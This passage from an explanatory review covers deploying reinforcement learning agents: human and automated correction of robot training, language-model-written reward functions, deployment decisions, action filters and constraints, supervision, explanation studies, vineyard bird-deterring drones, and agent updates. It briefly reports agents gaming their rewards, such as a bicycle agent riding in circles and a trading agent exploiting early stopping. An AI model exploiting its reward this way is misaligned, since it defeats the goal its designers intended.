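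In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), software compares each robot's attempt with recorded demonstrations and alerts an operator when the two differ too much, so that one person can supervise several robots. The software's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks, although it was 80% for hanging up a mug in a separate comparison. These robots learn by imitation, not RL, so the study is evidence about the human effort needed to monitor robots, not about whether RL needs teachers.

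In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the operator with a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, steers the robot back when it strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path. If the robot gets stuck, AutoSERL moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the main tests, AutoSERL permanently stopped intervening once the robot had completed an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

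*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) switches between the robot's own policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, and a program, structured around the task, that moves the arm and gripper. The system learns which of the three works best in each situation. It periodically leaves the robot unaided to test how much the robot can now do.

| Study | Physical tasks | Compared with | Success | Steps under human control |
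|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Six, such as toasting bread | HIL-SERL | 84.2% against 66.7% | 50.0% against 59.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Four, such as pouring marbles | Sirius, which needs constant watching | Up 25.9 points, over four times the gain with Sirius | Down 23.3 points, against 8.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Six, such as inserting a plug | SERL, with 20 demonstrations and no live help | 50 out of 50 on each task, against 0 to 20 | None |
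| Lin and colleagues | Five, such as folding a towel | HIL-SERL | 89.7% against 83.7% | 0.8% against 54.0% |

E2HiL also raised success and reduced human intervention on four tasks with a second robot, but people still controlled half the steps on the six tasks in the table. AutoSERL, a bigger change, reached a perfect score at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of its six tasks. On one of those five, hanging up a spoon, it reached that score in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. The robot also learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a demonstration that took 99.

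Those perfect scores came from tests where everything started in the same place each time. People also had to mark each success by hand and choose the recovery points beforehand. When Lin and colleagues tried AutoSERL on their own five tasks, it succeeded 73.7% of the time and people had to control 14.3% of the steps. In one attempt, the gripper closed without picking up a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path, and the robot went on to the destination without the ring. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a single demonstration can't prepare a robot for widely varied failures.

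In UniIntervene++, some form of assistance controlled the robots for 56% of the training steps, and nearly all of it was automated. When the researchers removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, the same as with no help at all. A person could still take over for safety, mostly early in training. These results support Taylor's advice to cheat. The evidence is much weaker for needing a person beside the robot to correct it, because demonstrations and software can now provide most of that correction on short benchtop tasks.

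### Rewards written by language models

Unlike the language-model systems described earlier, which write whole MDPs, some write only the reward. In Eureka (2024), GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code, and the system trained agents on them and used the results to improve the code. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts on 83% of 29 RL environments, including one in which a robot hand spins a pen. It also notes a drawback, that Eureka needs many full training runs.

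Later researchers have tried to make the search more efficient or improve its results. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods often needed extensive search or human feedback, and proposes dividing a task into short subtasks with simpler rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats reward design as a sequence of decisions for a language model to search through, and reports better results than earlier similar methods.

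People still have to define success, as they do with the systems that write whole MDPs. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Eureka improves its code by evaluating the agent's performance. A poor measure of performance would therefore lead to poor code. If a bank measured only the price of the shares bought, as in the earlier trading example, a more powerful search would just be quicker to find the trick of stopping early.

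The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient might help a company screen machine-written rewards before paying to train an agent on any of them. An expert could rank a dozen trajectories once, and the company could discard the rewards that conflict with that ranking. Neither user study tested this.

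## Deciding to deploy, supervising and updating the agent

Someone has to decide when to move the agent out of the simulator, or from a test site into regular use. Taylor says these decisions depend on how people assess the agent and how well they understand the risks and benefits of letting it act.

A high reward isn't enough to justify release, because the bicycle agent that rode in circles also earned one. If testers see behaviour they don't want, more training probably won't help, because the agent is already good at earning its reward, and the team may have to change the MDP. If the behaviour looks right, the team still needs a standard to judge it by. For an agent that controls a plant, Taylor suggests comparing it with the existing rule-based controller, or asking whether its policy is good enough for the plant to be profitable. If the plant already makes money, the comparison is the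 stricter test, because an agent could do worse than the old controller and still keep the plant profitable.

Retzlaff and colleagues describe testing in more detail in their survey. Developers look for glitches, while subject matter experts judge whether individual decisions and the overall behaviour make sense. A model can pass a test for the wrong reason, as with an image classifier that learned to spot a hospital's mark on X-rays instead of the signs of pneumonia. For a robot navigating a forest, the researchers recommend tests in different environments and with deliberate operator mistakes, such as sending it somewhere it can't reach.

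Tests often miss rare failures, though. A robot that has an accident on 1% of its runs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 test runs without one.

Retzlaff and colleagues divide the decision to deploy among many people. Developers, project owners and subject matter experts judge whether the agent is ready, the seller argues that it is safe, and the customer and end user decide where and how to use it. A company would need to decide in advance who can block deployment, because the developers know the agent best but usually also want it released.

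### Limits on what the agent can do

In his finance slides, Taylor points out that maximising the expected reward doesn't stop an agent from doing things it should never do, and may not account for risk correctly. Suppose a water plant's normal chemical dose gives a reward of 10 a day. A smaller dose gives 12 on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day the water fails the safety standard and the reward is −50. The smaller dose's average reward is 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−50) = 11.38, so the agent uses it every day and the plant fails the standard three or four times a year.

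The designer could raise the penalty above 188, where the smaller dose stops being worthwhile. But the agent learns about the penalty from failures, so the larger penalty makes no difference until the agent sees one. It has a 37% chance of seeing none in its first 100 days on the smaller dose.

Taylor's slides suggest three safeguards. One is an action filter, software that checks each action before the plant carries it out and blocks any that breaks a rule. For example, it could block the smaller dose when the river is muddy. The filter works from the first day, and the agent doesn't have to experience a failure first. However, somebody has to know the right rule, and a filter that is too cautious also blocks good actions. The shields in Retzlaff and colleagues' survey similarly keep an agent within set boundaries, both in training and in use.

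A company may also have a safe policy, such as its old controller, that can take over when readings leave a set range. It has to take over early enough, because a controller that runs a plant safely on a normal day may not be able to restore safe operation once the agent has let the filters clog.

The last safeguard is to add constraints to the problem itself. For the water plant, the agent would then solve

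maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

where r is the day's reward, c is 1 if the water fails the standard and 0 if it passes, and d is the failure rate that the company will accept. E means the average over many days. If the company accepts one failure in 1,000 days, the agent can use the smaller dose on at most one day in ten, for an average reward of about 10.14. A constraint of this kind still permits some failures, so it suits costs that a company can tolerate occasionally. For anything that must never happen, a filter is better.

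### A doctor in the room

These safeguards can run without a person on duty, but for surgery Taylor wants a doctor present with the knowledge and experience to catch the AI's silly mistakes. "I don't want a fully robotic surgeon now," he said on the podcast presented in Amii's *Humans Make AI Better with Matt Taylor* (2024). Since he said "now," he may change his mind as the technology improves.

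He also said that oversight is only part of what he means by a human in the loop. People and AI should work together repeatedly, each doing what they do best, and subject matter experts should be involved from the start. He gave the example of his current work on using machine learning to improve power grid use. A doctor who only approves or rejects finished decisions would fall short of this, although most regulators would probably accept it.

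Constant supervision has drawbacks, and Retzlaff and colleagues want their forest robot to alert its supervisor only when it needs help. They propose a warning light, like the ones in cars, that comes on when the agent is uncertain. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, 10 of them bad, and the light comes on for 8 of the bad ones and for 5% of the good ones. The supervisor checks about 58 decisions instead of 1,000, but two bad ones go through without a warning. Only about one warning in seven is for a bad decision, so a tired supervisor may start to ignore the warnings.

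The supervisor also needs time to act. Retzlaff and colleagues note that if a self-driving car's explanation arrives several seconds late, it is too late to intervene. In such cases a filter or an automatic stop is likely to help more than a person monitoring the system.

### Do explanations improve judgment?

Explainability is how well a developer can show people why an agent acts as it does. In his finance slides, Taylor says explanations can help customers, users and managers trust an agent, help developers find out what went wrong, and help sell the product. He adds that people might learn from the agent, as with AlphaGo, which found new strategies in Go. But he lists explainability among RL's weaknesses, as something "not well understood (yet)".

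Retzlaff and colleagues call explainability critical to RL's success in the real world. That seems too strong as a general rule, since RBC's clients use Aiden even though some of its inputs are trade secrets. The reasons for wanting explanations can also conflict. An explanation that helps sell a product only has to be convincing. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) points out that an explanation designed for debugging helps a researcher but doesn't help end users decide how much to trust the agent.

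In his slides on cooperative learning, Taylor reports that explanations can help people choose the better agent or anticipate what an agent will do. He cites a study then "under submission", which appears to be *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024), a paper he co-authored. Pierson's master's thesis, whose committee included Taylor, describes the experiment.

As Pierson explains in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, she trained eight agents to play Ms. Pacman, a game of collecting pellets and avoiding ghosts. She then adapted a method called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to make short videos of each agent's play. The standard method scores each moment by how much the choice of action matters:

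I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q is the agent's expected total reward, as in the advantage function. If the best move is worth 500 points and the worst 50, the score is 450 and the moment will probably be in the video. If every move is worth about 300, the moment will probably be left out. The method also avoids moments that look alike. For comparison, Pierson built a different kind of explanation from data collected during play.

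The 232 participants each answered questions about two agents from a set of four. Some saw the videos, some saw the explanations based on data, and some saw both. They had to predict the agents' next moves, identify which parts of the maze mattered to the agents and what put the agents at risk, and assess the agents' overall ability. The explanations based on data led to more correct answers than the videos, although the most helpful kind depended on the context. Participants' trust in an assessment did not directly correspond to how well they did.

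So a better explanation can improve people's judgment, but their confidence is a poor measure of whether it has. Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it can't show how well people would have done without one. It was also limited to a video game. Taylor adds in his slides that seeing what an agent knows should help a teacher teach it. He writes that this "seems obvious…", but Pierson's questions didn't test it.

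Other explanations also have weaknesses. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influence an agent's decision. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that the maps don't show how the agent uses those parts, and that people tend to read their existing beliefs into them. Summaries of a policy as rules or code can become too long to check. An expert can read ten blocks of code but would find a hundred very difficult to inspect.

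A company could test an explanation by showing operators 100 recorded decisions, 10 of them bad, with and without the explanation. It should count the bad decisions they stop and the good ones they stop by mistake. An operator who approves all 100 is right 90% of the time and may feel very sure of the agent, but stops none of the bad decisions.

### Drones over a vineyard

Taylor wanted much less supervision in a project that used drones to scare birds away from crops. The system was not a deployed RL agent. In the interview *Who is Professor Matthew Taylor?* (Olagunju, 2022), he described simple rules for treating anything moving above the horizon as a bird and flying towards it. He said it was better for drones to find and chase birds automatically, because paying an operator was much more expensive, but added that "we didn't get quite this far".

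In *Bird Deterrence in a Vineyard Using an Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, Bhusal, Khanal, Taylor and colleagues (2019) report that birds cost fruit growers in Washington state more than $80 million a year. They filmed a 30 × 30 metre section of a vineyard from 7 to 9 a.m. on five consecutive days in September 2016, and flew a drone on three of them. Software counted birds as they crossed the edge of the plot. Bird activity was more than four times as high on the days without flights. Flights over the whole plot with sounds worked better than flights with visual deterrents.

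The counting software is unlikely to explain the difference. About 84% of the crossings it counted were real, and it found 87% of the real ones, so its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The small number of days is a bigger problem. Even if both days without flights had been busier than all three days with them, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The researchers called for trials in several fields over several years.

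Some of that work followed. The trade magazine Good Fruit Grower reports that in 2017 and 2018 experiments led by Taylor's co-author Manoj Karkee, a vineyard had 3.5 to 5.1 times as many bird visits without a drone as with one. Karkee cautioned that the weather differed between days and that birds might get used to drones. Catherine Lindell, an ornithologist at Michigan State University, got inconclusive results in cherry orchards. The evidence that drones scare birds is fairly good, but it's much less clear how well they would work over many seasons.

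Automating the drones was harder. Shivam Goel's master's thesis, *Engineering a Smart Scarecrow* (2017), which Taylor supervised as committee chair, aimed for a fully autonomous drone. It reported 63.1% accuracy in detecting birds and a prototype camera system that could measure distances accurately up to 7 metres, less than a quarter of the width of the vineyard plot.

Karkee's group later built an automated system, but Taylor did not co-author the 2022 paper that Edlin cites in *Automated drones could scare birds off agricultural fields*. According to that Washington State University article, the group tested the system's two parts separately. Cameras detected and counted birds in real fields, while very small drones flew over small plots with simulated birds. Bhusal, in *UNMANNED AERIAL SYSTEM (UAS) FOR BIRD DAMAGE CONTROL IN WINE GRAPES*, reports a success rate of about 90% for automated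 missions against incoming and settled birds. Tests with simulated birds can show whether a drone reaches its target, but not whether a real starling would leave.

US law is also an obstacle. The standard rules for small drones require the pilot to be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight (CustomsMobile, *Visual line of sight aircraft operation*). One person may not pilot more than one drone at a time (govinfo, 2022), so a grower with four drones in the air would need four pilots. Even a preprogrammed flight needs a pilot who can take direct command (National Academies).

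This may soon change, because the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules in August 2025 for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones.

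Taylor's preferences for surgery and vineyards are consistent if the need for supervision depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A surgical robot's mistake could kill someone, while a drone that chases a leaf only wastes some battery. But Taylor also told Olagunju that his simple rule would mistake a distant plane for a bird. The grower pays for the drone's operator, but the people in the plane bear some of the risk, which is a good reason not to let the grower decide whether the drone needs supervision.

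### Keeping the agent up to date

Taylor lists several maintenance problems that can arise once an agent is running, including changes to the plant, the available data and the company's aims. If a plant replaces its pumps, the same actions have different effects, and the agent may need to retrain from scratch because its old records describe the plant with the old pumps. If the company installs a new sensor, developers have to work out how to add its readings to the state, and the old records won't contain them. If the company decides to care more about energy use, somebody has to change the reward. The old records are more useful in this case because developers can rescore them under the new reward, provided the records include energy use.

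Retzlaff and colleagues say developers can freeze the policy, let it keep learning, or retrain it when the environment changes. Freezing works well if the task stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* gives the example of an agent that beat champion human drivers in Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, then raced it without further learning because the cars and the goal didn't change much between races.

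Health apps that send people messages at useful moments are much harder. Users differ, their needs change, and phone technology can change a lot in a few years. The agent can't experiment freely, because someone who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app. The survey recommends a cycle in which the agent learns while in use, people analyse the data between deployments, and the team releases a revised version.

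Continual learning also weakens the original decision to release an agent, because the policy running in June is no longer the one people approved in January. A cautious company could train a copy and test each update before switching over. Its staff would then have to judge what had changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that people who give an agent feedback need to understand how its policy has changed as a result, and cites research showing that trust depends on how developers communicate such changes.

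NTWIST's factory scheduler shows why a company might accept this extra work. A complicated part may need several machines in a fixed order, each with a worker who might also be needed elsewhere. Sahoo said, according to Amii's account of his talk, that the pretrained scheduler worked well as long as nothing changed. He said adding the RL component, which keeps learning, made the models work five times better, and the combination did far better than either part alone.

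These are the company's own figures, and Amii doesn't report what "five times better" measures. Its figure for the drill-head maker's lead time covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much RL contributed. Some of the adjustment may not need continual learning. If the state includes which machines are working, a frozen policy can already have learned what to do when one breaks. Further learning helps when the pattern of breakdowns changes, for example when an ageing machine starts to break down every week. If overtime costs become more important to the factory than lead times, the agent won't learn this unless a person changes the reward.

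That is awkward for the firms with no RL staff that Taylor worries about. A factory that buys from a company such as NTWIST gets access to specialists, but may then depend on the vendor for every change of goal. Before signing, the factory could ask who will update the reward, how quickly, and whether its own staff can switch back to the old scheduler in the meantime.
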